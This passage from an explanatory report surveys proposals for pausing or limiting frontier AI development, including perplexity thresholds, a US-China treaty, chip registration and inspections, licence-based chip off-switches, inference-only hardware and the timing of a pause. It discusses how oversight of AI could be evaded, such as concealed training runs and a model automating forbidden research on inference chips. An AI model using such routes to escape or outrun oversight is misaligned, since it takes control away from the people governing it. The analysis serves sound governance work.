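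2. They take the logarithm of the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next, and drop the minus sign.
3. The average of these figures over the whole text is the log-perplexity. Raising *e* (about 2.718) to that power gives the perplexity.

If a model gave the right tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its log-perplexity would be about 1.39 and its perplexity 4. On average, it would be as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better.

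Pachocki published scores for OpenAI's models on the company's internal code. The table converts them to perplexities, assuming he used natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI reports at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 could reason usefully in steps |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | A model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics |
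| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | No model yet, but Pachocki expects further transformative abilities |

The differences look small beside the changes in ability, and Pachocki says that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. He sees this as a reason for a limit. Companies would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to pass a specific milestone, such as developing a successor to the current monitors that read a model's written reasoning. The companies would then agree on the next limit.

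Perplexity has an advantage over compute because it also reflects better algorithms. If a company finds a way to get the same predictions from a tenth of the compute, its model could fall below a compute threshold while its perplexity stayed the same. A company can also measure perplexity repeatedly during a training run and stop when it reaches the limit.

But the perplexity score leaves out everything that developers do after the main training run. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite coming almost three years apart. OpenAI made most of its progress in that period by training models to reason at length, which does not lower perplexity. A limit set at GPT-4's score in 2023 would therefore have allowed nearly all of that progress. Pachocki acknowledges this gap and wants to use perplexity alongside other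 measurements.

Companies also use different training data and test texts, and divide text into tokens differently, so a score of 0.7 at one company may not be equivalent to 0.7 at another. Microsoft's AI chief made this objection, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's scores without access to its code. No text is perfectly predictable, so perplexity has a floor, but nobody knows how low it is. As models approach that floor, smaller improvements in the score may represent larger jumps in ability, so a limit there would have to be very precise.

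On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, gave a broader reason for limits in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that something vastly beyond human understanding might be beyond human control even if its builders had aligned it perfectly. They want to limit how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people, though the limit could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Most proposed halts would end once researchers had solved alignment, but Altman and Brockman would keep a limit even then. Perplexity, which they call their closest approximation to a model's IQ, does not show how a model compares with a person, so they would need another measure to apply this principle.

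The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that Pachocki gave neither a first limit nor a date for it. Altman and Brockman did not provide them either. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* adds that they did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that exceeded a limit, and that they gave governments no specific role. The plan so far proposes a standard but no authority to enforce it. A government could provide that authority by writing the limits into a law like Amodei's. Diario TI reports that Amodei welcomed the perplexity measure as a step towards a common scale.

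Nothing in OpenAI's plan would stop the example company today. But if the companies had agreed on a common test text and a limit of 0.70, and the new model was on course for 0.69, the company would have to halt training near the end of the run and wait until its monitoring improved. If it broke its promise and finished the run, its only penalty would be the anger of its rivals and the public.

### A treaty that halts progress

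The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI in 2025 is the most detailed plan for an international halt. The United States and China would lead it through an Executive Council, which could later admit other powerful countries. The council would be small so that it could change the rules quickly. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections. Both countries could also gather their own intelligence, because neither would rely on the other's word.

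The treaty divides training runs into three bands:

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

The upper limit is deliberately low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model and setting the limit too high could be disastrous. A company could not even repeat the training run for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using existing models.

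Member countries would also find the AI chips already in use, gather them in monitored facilities and track new ones as factories produced them. Inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones.

A compute limit alone would gradually lose its effect. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, after two years a training run at the limit would produce abilities that once took nine times as much compute. The treaty therefore also restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer or make violations harder to detect. Governments would enforce this through their own laws, and inspectors would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers.

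These restrictions reach further into ordinary science than any other restraint on AI in this section. Scher and colleagues call them narrowly targeted, but a method that makes training more efficient is useful for a medical model as well as a dangerous one. Officials would have to decide in advance which kinds of mathematics and computer science might help to produce superintelligence. The biologists who deferred two kinds of experiment in 1974 had an easier task, because they could describe exactly what they wanted people to stop doing.

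Countries that refused to join would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them. The coalition could also impose economic sanctions and visa bans and, if necessary, "disrupt" the development of superintelligence. That term is broad enough to include sabotage or military force. Countries that joined would be offered security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Scher and colleagues think the United States and China could get nearly every other country to join.

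They acknowledge that the world would give up useful abilities that future models might have had, that the United States would lose its lead, and that inspections could leak secrets. They also accept that governments lack the political will to sign such an agreement now, and set out stages that could lead up to it.

The example run is 1,000 times larger than the treaty allows, so the company could not begin it. The company could still sell its current models, but much of its research into better training methods would also become illegal.

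### One laboratory for the world

Another way to end the race is to let only one institution in the world develop advanced AI. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, for this role. Its member countries would impose a moratorium on advanced AI development by everyone else, though companies could continue to build narrow AI, which does one kind of task. The consortium would work under tight security, concentrate on safety and share the benefits among its members. The proposal does not address how governments might come to accept the consortium or what rules would enforce the moratorium.

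MAGIC would make any advanced training run outside the consortium illegal, so inspectors would not have to judge a run's purpose. This was also the main practical advantage of the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946. The consortium could also spread its chips among many countries, as the Authority would have spread its plants. But a finished model's weights are a file, so a government that stole one copy would have the whole model.

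Many people call such a project a "CERN for AI", after the European laboratory near Geneva where countries share the cost of particle accelerators. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, argued in 2024 for pooling the resources of many countries and companies in one civilian effort. Others use the phrase for projects that involve no restraint. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, made the comparison in 2025 when she announced shared computing centres to help Europe compete.

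CERN cannot stop anyone else from doing physics, and an AI laboratory with the same limit could make the race more dangerous by adding a competitor. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, with μ = 2, *e* = 1 and nobody knowing how capable any team is, five teams produce a 60% chance of disaster. A new international laboratory that did not replace any of them would be a sixth team and raise the chance to 67%. If all the teams merged into one, the chance would fall to zero. The model exaggerates the danger of a sixth team if that team cares less about winning than the companies do.

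The zero is also misleading because the model assumes that a team can make its AI completely safe by taking enough precautions. Scher and colleagues reject joint projects because, they argue, nobody knows how to align very advanced AI with human values, so a laboratory without rivals could still build something it cannot control. Supporters of a joint laboratory can reply that it would be free to wait, unlike competing companies. Whether it did wait would depend on its members, who might become impatient for the benefits they had paid for.

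MAGIC would stop the example company from training its model, whatever its safeguards. But the consortium could train the same model itself if its members approved, perhaps with the company's former engineers and chips. Any penalty for a company that ignored the moratorium would come from its own government.

### An international standards body

Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, sees little hope that the United States and China will soon agree on a binding treaty about the pace of AI. In a Foreign Affairs article of December 3, 2026, which the Greek site Zougla published in translation, he recommended a new international organisation that would only set standards for AI. He called it a realistic near-term option and modelled it partly on the boards that govern global finance.

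Those boards have influence without much formal power. The Basel Committee, made up of central banks and bank supervisors, agrees on how much capital banks should hold against losses, but its rules aren't binding until countries put them into law. The Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering, reviews countries' laws and publishes lists of those that fall short. Banks elsewhere then treat business with a listed country as risky, which gives its government a reason to improve its laws.

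"International Governance of Civilian AI", a 2023 paper by Trager and several colleagues, sets out an AI version. An international organisation would certify countries, rather than companies, whose laws and regulators met agreed standards. Member countries could refuse to sell AI chips to an uncertified country, or to import goods it had made with the help of AI. The organisation would not need to inspect thousands of companies, and each government would keep control of its own regulators, but the scheme would be only as effective as the weakest regulator in any certified country.

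Countries without frontier laboratories could apply similar pressure. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr. Countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and members of the European Union would open their combined markets only to companies that meet common safety requirements, including independent audits and mandatory tests before deployment. A company might comply because it wants the customers, even if its own government has passed no law. Losing access to those markets would matter less to a company that expects to gain far more from superintelligence than from selling chatbots abroad.

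An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would go further and carry out inspections. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion column, suggests reserving these for the most capable systems and basing them on compute monitoring. Beneath the inspections there would be binding national laws, capability thresholds that trigger testing, shared reports of serious incidents, and a scientific panel to establish the facts. The agency could tell other countries that the example run was larger than its owner had declared, but it could not halt the run unless governments gave it more power than the IAEA has.

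A standards body would have no direct power over the example company. If the standards required a certain quality of monitoring and the United States had adopted them, American regulators could make the company improve its software before the run. If the United States had not adopted them, the run would go ahead in March, but the company might have to delay its autumn launch in the member countries until an auditor had approved the model.

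### The designs side by side

The table gives OpenAI's proposal its own row because, unlike Amodei's speed limit, it does not depend on a law.

| Design | Who decides | What triggers action | What it can forbid | Penalty | The example run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National agency (Sanders and Casar) | A cabinet-level US agency | Advanced development during the pause; later, a system that meets the definition of superintelligence | Training, use and possession | Dissolution; up to 20 years in prison | Stopped, perhaps for good |
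| Legal speed limit (Amodei) | A US agency with licensed testers | A new capability level, unacceptable risk, or use of a new model on its successors | Training, internal use or release without adequate safeguards | The agency blocks the model; the company can still be sued | Allowed if safeguards suffice; work on the successor waits 60 to 90 days |
| Agreed limits (OpenAI) | The companies | Perplexity and other measurements | Going past a limit before monitoring improves | None stated | Allowed today; halted near the end under a limit of 0.70 |
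| Treaty (Scher and colleagues) | A council led by the US and China | Compute above 10²⁴ FLOP, or restricted research | Training and some research | National law for companies; sanctions or disruption for countries | Stopped before it starts |
| Joint laboratory (MAGIC) | Member countries | Any advanced development outside the consortium | All such development | Left to member countries | Stopped at the company; the consortium may do it instead |
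| Standards body (Trager) | An international organisation, through national regulators | Failure to meet a standard | Nothing directly | In the 2023 version, loss of trade and chips | Allowed, with a possible delay to sales abroad |

The results depend on the company being American. If it moved the run to a country that had joined no agreement, the Sanders-Casar agency and Amodei's regulator might still punish the American owners and staff, but they would have no power over a foreign competitor doing the same thing. Sanders and Casar would leave that problem to diplomacy and export controls. MAGIC's moratorium would bind only its members. A standards body could make the competitor's products harder to sell. The MIRI coalition could cut off the competitor's supply of chips and, as a last resort, attack the project.

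The designs also require different kinds of information. Under the MIRI treaty, an estimate of compute would be enough to prohibit the example run, and the company would know that figure before March. Amodei's agency would have to judge whether the safeguards matched the model's abilities, some of which might appear only after training had begun. That judgement would let more useful work go ahead, but the company could dispute it.

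Governments could combine some of these designs. The US could pass a law like Amodei's now and later use the same agency to enforce a compute limit negotiated with China. An international body could define the capability levels, so that a laboratory in one country did not face stricter rules than its rivals elsewhere. A national ban and a joint laboratory are harder to combine. Sanders and Casar would forbid anyone to develop superintelligence, so a consortium of governments that hoped to build it safely would need an exemption.

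## Could it detect and stop a forbidden training run?

An authority that prohibits large training runs has to detect unreported ones. This requires verification, a way for one party to check that another is keeping to an agreement. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists many things governments might want to confirm, including the compute in a training run, the safety tests a developer carried out, and how people use the finished model. Compute is probably the easiest of these to check, because it requires equipment that very few companies can make.

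One Dutch company, ASML, builds all extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the circuits of the most advanced chips. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* notes that each machine travels on 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and that ASML depends on a single German firm, Zeiss, for its mirrors. *AI breakout time* adds that investigators can trace a $400 million purchase much more easily than a $40,000 one, roughly the price of a single AI chip. Aaron Scher, one of the drafters of the MIRI treaty, estimates in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025) that about three factories make all the main processors, though he calls the figure speculative.

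Large data centres are also hard to hide. Scher says one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, uses about as much electricity as an average home, so a site with 50,000 of them draws as much power as a town. Companies usually announce such sites anyway, because they want local support.

### The layers of verification

Most plans combine several kinds of checks, so that a cheat who gets past one may still fail another. A typical sequence runs as follows:

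1. Owners register their chips. Officials compare the declarations with sales records, tax returns and electricity use, and factories report where they send each new chip.
2. Owners move their chips into facilities open to inspection. The treaty by Scher and colleagues would let nobody keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s elsewhere, a cluster that cost about $500,000 in 2025.
3. Inspectors count the chips and keep regular access to them. A government that suspects a secret data centre in another country can ask for a "challenge inspection", as it can under the treaty banning chemical weapons.
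4. Inspectors monitor power use and workloads to tell whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one.
5. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies report what the inspectors have missed.

Registration works best for new chips. Tax records may help locate existing ones. The statistician William Fithian told Nautilus that businesses have a strong reason to declare expensive computers to the tax authorities, since they would otherwise lose large deductions. *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (Krueger, 2026) reports an analysis by a team including Krueger and Fithian, which suggests that governments could locate more than 99.9% of existing chips. Scher is less sure about small data centres. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) adds that smuggled chips may have no formal records, and that governments may refuse to let foreigners count the chips at military sites.

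The trade in restricted chips offers some evidence on both sides. In November 2026 the US government began requiring licences for AI chips bound for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. In ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, the former US official Chris McGuire says that the four Asian countries had become some of the world's largest importers of AI chips relative to their economies, and calls the region a massive smuggling hub. The imports showed up in trade figures, as Fithian would expect, but the government took years to act. ChinaTalk also estimates that Chinese companies get about two-fifths of their AI compute through a loophole that lets them rent chips in other countries. A register would therefore have to record who uses each chip as well as where it is.

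### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors can make a large training run very inefficient by restricting the connections between groups of chips. During training, these groups work on different data and repeatedly exchange updates to the model's weights. Groups that only answer customers' questions have little to send each other, so customers can still use the models under the restriction.

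Inspectors can also rerun a small sample of the work on other machines and compare the results with the record the owner keeps of what the chips calculated. If the results match, the record is probably accurate. This takes much less computation than repeating everything, but the owner has to reveal enough about the work for somebody else to reproduce it.

Having each chip report on itself would be most convenient. Scher considers this the ideal but warns that current chips are not secure enough, because a government that wanted to cheat would own the chips and could tamper with them. In 2025 he described the whole field as early-stage research, and in late 2026 Fithian said the tools still needed time. If governments did not trust any of these methods, Barnett suggests disconnecting the chips as a last resort and letting a rival's inspectors confirm that they have no power. That would be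 convincing, but nobody could use the chips for anything else.

Detection is only useful if somebody can then stop the run. Usually that would be the police or a court in the country concerned. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a quicker way, a chip that stops working unless the authority keeps renewing its licence:

1. A circuit on the chip generates a random number that it has never used before.
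2. The authority signs the number with a secret digital key and sends it back as a licence.
3. The circuit checks the signature against a matching public key, which the manufacturer has built permanently into the hardware.
4. If no valid licence arrives, the circuit stops working.

An old licence can't be reused because the number changes each time. The design's sample calculation assumes that each chip has about 1,000 of these circuits and that each circuit needs two licences a day. At that rate, an authority could shut down a chip within about half a day by issuing no more licences. But manufacturers would have to build the circuits into new chips, and the millions of chips already in use do not have them.

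### How many chips a forbidden run needs

Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is roughly what an H100 achieves in a large training run. A thousand chips then perform 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, so they take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to perform 10²⁴ operations. The table gives the times for a run at the limit in the MIRI treaty and for the 10²⁷ FLOP run that the imaginary company in the previous section wanted to start.

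| Number of chips | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 79 years |
| 20,000 | 35 hours | 4 years |
| 240,000 | 3 hours | 4 months |

The 16-chip limit makes sense because anyone who kept to it would need about five years to reach the treaty's ceiling on training compute. The treaty counts chips in H100 equivalents because newer chips are faster.

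The table also helps explain why well-informed people disagree about how easy cheating would be. In June 2026 Anthropic warned that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos" (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock*, 2026). Fithian thinks the scale of the work helps inspectors. He estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, and compares hiding such a run to stealing the Louvre's entire Renaissance collection instead of just the *Mona Lisa*.

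Fithian is talking about runs that would advance the frontier. A run just above the MIRI limit would need 1,000 chips for a month. At 2025 prices those chips would cost about $31 million, which many companies and almost any government could afford. Krueger's 99.9% is ambiguous in the same way. If the world had 20 million AI chips, the missing 0.1% would be 20,000. Someone who gathered them all in one place could pass the MIRI limit in a day and a half, but would need four years to match the example run.

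A higher limit is easier to enforce because only an enormous project can break it. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit out of caution, accepting that it would require more intrusive inspections.

### How better algorithms weaken a threshold

The faster algorithms improve, the sooner a fixed threshold stops being useful. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. The table applies both figures, and one in between, to a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today.

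| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after two years | Time until the run fits under 10²⁴ FLOP | Time until 16 chips could do it in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 6.3 years | 7.7 years |
| 10-fold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 3 years | 3.7 years |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.7 years | 2.1 years |

At the slowest estimated rate, the authority would have years to lower its limit, but at the fastest, a cluster too small to require declaration could reproduce today's frontier models in about two years. The estimates come from a period when researchers were free to look for improvements and had more compute every year to test them. A pause would probably slow their progress, but nobody knows by how much.

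An authority could lower the threshold as algorithms improved, but it would then have to inspect smaller and smaller clusters, which belong to universities, hospitals and ordinary businesses. Barnett thinks control through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Better methods of training across distant sites would cause a similar problem, because developers could combine clusters that were each small enough to escape monitoring. Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, whereas governments that refuse inspections today could still agree to them later.

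### Who would need watching

Verification would get harder during a pause if countries kept building data centres to serve customers, even with no new algorithms. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that both stop training when one is six months behind the other. If the follower secretly restarted at the beginning of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the point where the leader stopped. Total compute doubles every six months in the model, so if the follower restarted two years into the pause, it could catch up in less than six months. The leader would then have less time to notice and respond, and would have to pay for more monitoring to deter cheating.

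With Gan's figures, monitoring stops being worth its cost after about 19 months. Halving that cost would extend the agreement to almost 32 months, and doubling it would make the agreement unworkable from the start. The payoffs and costs are invented, so these results don't predict how long a real pause would last, but they show why cheaper inspection tools could matter as much as goodwill.

If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. China seems to be well behind at present. Fithian told Nautilus that the whole country has less hardware than OpenAI. He said China has been trying to build the entire chip supply chain at home, but it can make only the second-best type of lithography machine and still needs components from overseas.

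If he is right about the hardware, American companies own most of the chips that could be used to advance the frontier in secret. At first, then, China would have more reason to demand inspections, though American debate usually concentrates on whether China would cheat. China's smaller stock of chips would slow a secret project but not rule one out, because the gap in capability is only about six months and Chinese companies have also rented chips abroad.

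### A "hardwired" pause

In October 2026 Fithian, the philosopher Wesley Holliday and more than 20 colleagues published a working paper on how to stop the stock of training chips from growing. Their "hardwired" pause would last about ten years. Factories would switch from chips that can train frontier models to inference-only chips, which can run existing models but are useless in practice for training new ones.

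Training a model demands more of a chip than running it, which is called inference. During inference, the chip passes the input through the model's weights once for each piece of text it produces. During training, it also has to work backwards from each error to calculate how much every weight contributed, then adjust the weights. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) explains that this takes extra operations, much more memory for intermediate results, and more precise arithmetic. A designer can leave these features out of an inference-only chip, which may make it cheaper and faster. The manufacturer could also restrict the chip to models that have passed safety tests.

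The most extreme version has a single model built into its circuits. The start-up Taalas already sells one, the HC1, which contains a small Meta model with 8 billion weights. According to AI Central's *Hardwired*, Taalas reports that the HC1 produces text about 74 times as fast as an Nvidia H200. At the same density, a model with a trillion weights would need about 125 of these chips. The HC1 also has some rewritable memory for adapters, small sets of extra weights that customise the model, so an authority would have to decide how much adjustment to allow.

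Existing training chips would remain in use at first. Governments would register them and check that nobody was training frontier models on them, then phase them out as inference-only chips became available. Some could stay in use in internationally run "preserves" for research that scientists declared in advance and carried out openly. A thief or smuggler would gain little from the inference-only chips because, unlike Nvidia's chips, they couldn't be used to train models.

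This would remove much of the difficulty that Gan describes, because new data centres would no longer give a cheat more training compute. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) had suggested a related division, with separate rules for research chips and for chips that serve customers. Governments could relax those rules quickly because they would be in updatable software. A hardwired pause would take longer to undo, which would make it more durable but also more harmful if it turned out to be a mistake.

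Krueger says the plan would not wreck the American economy, because people could keep using AI and companies could keep building data centres for it. Writing in Mint with the economist Barry Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday add that chips with a built-in model are unattractive today because a better model soon replaces it. A pause would give such chips a longer useful life. This is a plausible answer to the fear that every data centre would fall idle, but it does less to address the concerns of investors who have paid for future models, or of companies that would have to retire their training chips early.

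The three also list weaknesses in their plan. Leaders in Washington and Beijing might lose patience, and an incomplete count of existing chips could undermine confidence. Inspectors would have to watch chip factories closely. The companies that owned the approved models could become protected monopolies unless governments regulated them.

The plan's length is harder to defend. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday say the pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how fast training becomes more efficient. If efficiency tripled every year for ten years, a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today would need only 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, and 16 old H100s could train it in about a month. A ten-year pause would work only if algorithmic progress slowed sharply or inspectors found nearly every old chip. The authority would probably have to restrict research as well.

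### Restricting research

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) says authorities may need to limit algorithmic research, depending on how capable AI has become. Barnett thinks any pause longer than a few months would need some limits of this kind. But inspectors can't count ideas the way they count chips. A researcher can develop a better training method with a notebook and a few chips, then pass it on in a short message.

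Scher thinks a legal ban on such research would have a precedent. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made some information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thought of it, a doctrine known as "born secret". The government relied on it in 1979 to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after another publication printed similar information. The courts never finally decided whether the doctrine was constitutional. AI research would be even harder to keep secret, since much of it has been public for decades.

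Inspectors could keep track of leading researchers and interview them regularly. Barnett believes that few people can significantly advance the frontier, which would make tracking them easier, and a government that recruited many of them for a secret project might attract attention. New methods also need testing, and a test at frontier scale takes many chips. But researchers could move to a country that refused to cooperate, and governments might keep inspectors out of their classified programmes, even those unrelated to AI. Scher calls verification of a research ban one of the weak points of his plan.

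Interviews would become much less useful if AI models did most of the research. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned in November 2026 that AI could speed up its own development as soon as 2027, The Straits Times reported. Holliday argues that inference-only chips would prevent recursive self-improvement through training, because a model could not use them to train its successor. Barnett worries that a model able to automate AI research could make rapid progress on algorithms through inference alone. It could design a better training method on inference-only chips, and somebody with a few old training chips could then use that method.

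Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest a less drastic approach in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, one that does not require anyone to police ideas. They find good evidence that AI is taking over more of the research but are less sure how much this will speed up progress. They want companies to tell the government more about their automated research now. If the automation passed a threshold at which severe risks were likely, the government would give companies incentives to shift resources from the riskiest work to safety or to spreading the benefits of existing models. An authority could do this if a few laboratories cooperated, but it would not reach a secret project.

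To stop trained models from doing forbidden research, an authority would have to monitor inference as well as training. It could look for signs of such research in the workloads, or allow chips to run only models that cannot do it well. Either would be a far larger task than monitoring training. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but Barnett notes that only a few are needed to run it. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and a government could not prove that it had deleted every copy of a model. Barnett therefore thinks an authority should prevent dangerous models from being trained.

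## When should restraint begin, and what should end it?

An authority that could stop a training run would have to decide when to do so. It could waste the time it gained by stepping in too early, or step in only after a dangerous model was already running. It would also need a way to tell when training could safely resume.

### Arguments against an early start

Amodei thinks the models of 2023 were too weak to learn from because they were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. This is a good objection to pausing to study weak models, but a pause can serve other purposes. Governments could have spent 2023 counting chips, developing inspection tools and negotiating, none of which requires a capable model. The objection could also be repeated indefinitely, since somebody in 2029 could say that the models of 2026 had been too primitive.

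A premature pause might also use up political support. Bostrom (2026) warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that people may conclude an early pause was pointless and refuse a later one that matters more. Even an unsuccessful call for a pause could discredit those who made it if no catastrophe follows. So far this has not happened. The 2023 letter failed and no catastrophe followed, yet far more people in the industry supported some form of restraint in 2026. But that does not show how the public would react to an actual pause that seemed unnecessary.

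### The overhang

During a ban on large training runs, factories can still make chips and researchers can still develop new methods. The unused stock of both is called an overhang, and developers can use all of it at once when the ban ends.

Suppose the stock of AI chips doubles every six months, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. After a two-year pause, developers would have 16 times as many chips, and each chip would achieve nine times as much. The first training run afterward could therefore be 144 times as powerful as the last one before the pause. Without the pause, the same improvement would have been spread over several generations of models, and people could have looked for problems in each. Bostrom fears such a jump could be riskier than steady progress. In an extreme case, the pause might last until dangerous models could run on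 ordinary consumer hardware.

One reply is that the model that follows a two-year pause would probably be no more capable than the one developers would have had by then without the pause, and safety researchers would have gained two years. Algorithms would also improve more slowly if nobody could test them at full scale. An authority could limit the overhang by restricting the production of training chips, as the "hardwired" pause would, or release it gradually. If it doubled the ceiling on training compute every three months, developers would need a year to use the sixteenfold increase in chips. The ninefold gain from algorithms would still come at once, unless the authority had lowered the ceiling during the pause to offset it.

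*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows that the extra chips accumulated during a pause could even be useful. The paper models an 18-month period that starts when AI can automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, an illustrative figure taken from the AI Futures Project. The modelled laboratory normally spends half its compute on making its AI more capable. If it pauses for a year at the start, its compute quadruples, and it can then follow its original schedule using only an eighth of the total, leaving the rest for safety work or customers.

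In Gan's example, a one-year pause at the start, with research compute moved into safety work, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15% if the laboratory returns to its old pace afterwards. The chance is 20% if a similar pause begins six weeks later and the laboratory then puts its usual half of a much larger stock of compute into capability research. The overhang of compute therefore cancels only a small part of the benefit. But a company in a race would have little reason to return to its old pace when it had the chips to go faster, so an authority would have to restrain it after the pause as well.

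### The case against waiting

Waiting is also dangerous if AI speeds up its own development. In Gan's scenario, models improve slowly for about 15 months, then make the second half of their progress in the next three. About three-quarters of the danger falls in those last three months. An authority that waited for the halfway point and then needed six months to act would be three months too late.

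A very late pause could increase the risk, because a dangerous model that is already in use remains dangerous during the pause. In the same scenario, a pause that starts after month 16.7 does more harm than good, even if the laboratory moves all its capability research into safety. This result depends on the assumption that the danger ends with the 18-month period. If the danger continued afterwards, a late pause would have more of it left to reduce.

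Some evidence suggests that the acceleration has started. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez explains that Anthropic promised stronger security and monitoring by the time AI sped up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026, Anthropic said that its models had not reached that threshold. METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. Its best guess was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on tasks that are easy to measure, and that about 80% of the speed-up came from AI. The true speed-up could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

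METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. Still, the wide range shows that even evaluators with unusual access could not be certain whether the company had crossed its own threshold. An authority that waited for proof might therefore wait too long.

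Other measurements suggest that people still have time to act. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents are improving rapidly, but they still failed at more than half of these tasks, and the company describes its human researchers as central to the work.

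### How quickly institutions and models change

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's best-known measure of progress, the time horizon. Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, then see which ones a model can do. The model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes with 50% success. A model with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes people two hours.

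Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months and reach up to 27 hours. If that pace continued, a 27-hour horizon would double about 12 times in 43 months, growing roughly 4,000-fold to more than 50 years of full-time work. The International Atomic Energy Agency took about that long to establish, from Eisenhower's proposal in December 1953 until its statute came into force in July 1957.

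This calculation is not a forecast, and its result is very sensitive to the doubling time. METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. At that rate, the horizon would double only six times in 43 months, growing from 27 hours to about one year of full-time work. METR also cautioned that the trend depends somewhat on the choice of tasks, and that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

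Time horizons may also exaggerate what models can do in an ordinary job. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the tasks are tidier than real work because a computer has to be able to score them. OpenAI's figures support him, since its agents completed fewer than half of two-to-four-hour tasks while METR was measuring horizons of up to 27 hours. Some of METR's newer tests need judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

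Some institutions act faster than an international agency. The United States issued its rules for recombinant DNA less than two years after the scientists' first letter, and OpenAI paused its own training within weeks of the Hugging Face attack. An authority that needed a new treaty before it could act would be at the greatest disadvantage.

### When does more delay stop paying?

Bostrom's argument for haste begins with the 170,000 people who die every day, or about 62 million a year. If superintelligence could cure disease and ageing, it could prevent many of those deaths, and a delay would let them happen, though the delay would also save lives if safety research made a catastrophe less likely in the meantime.

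Suppose a catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people alive, while success would immediately prevent every death. Lowering the risk by one percentage point then saves 82 million lives on average, so another year of delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by at least 0.76 points. Suppose also that the risk starts at 20% and each year of safety work removes a tenth of what remains.

| Year of delay | Risk at the start of the year | Fall during the year | Lives saved on average |
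|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 20% | 2 points | 164 million |
| 5th | 13.1% | 1.3 points | 108 million |
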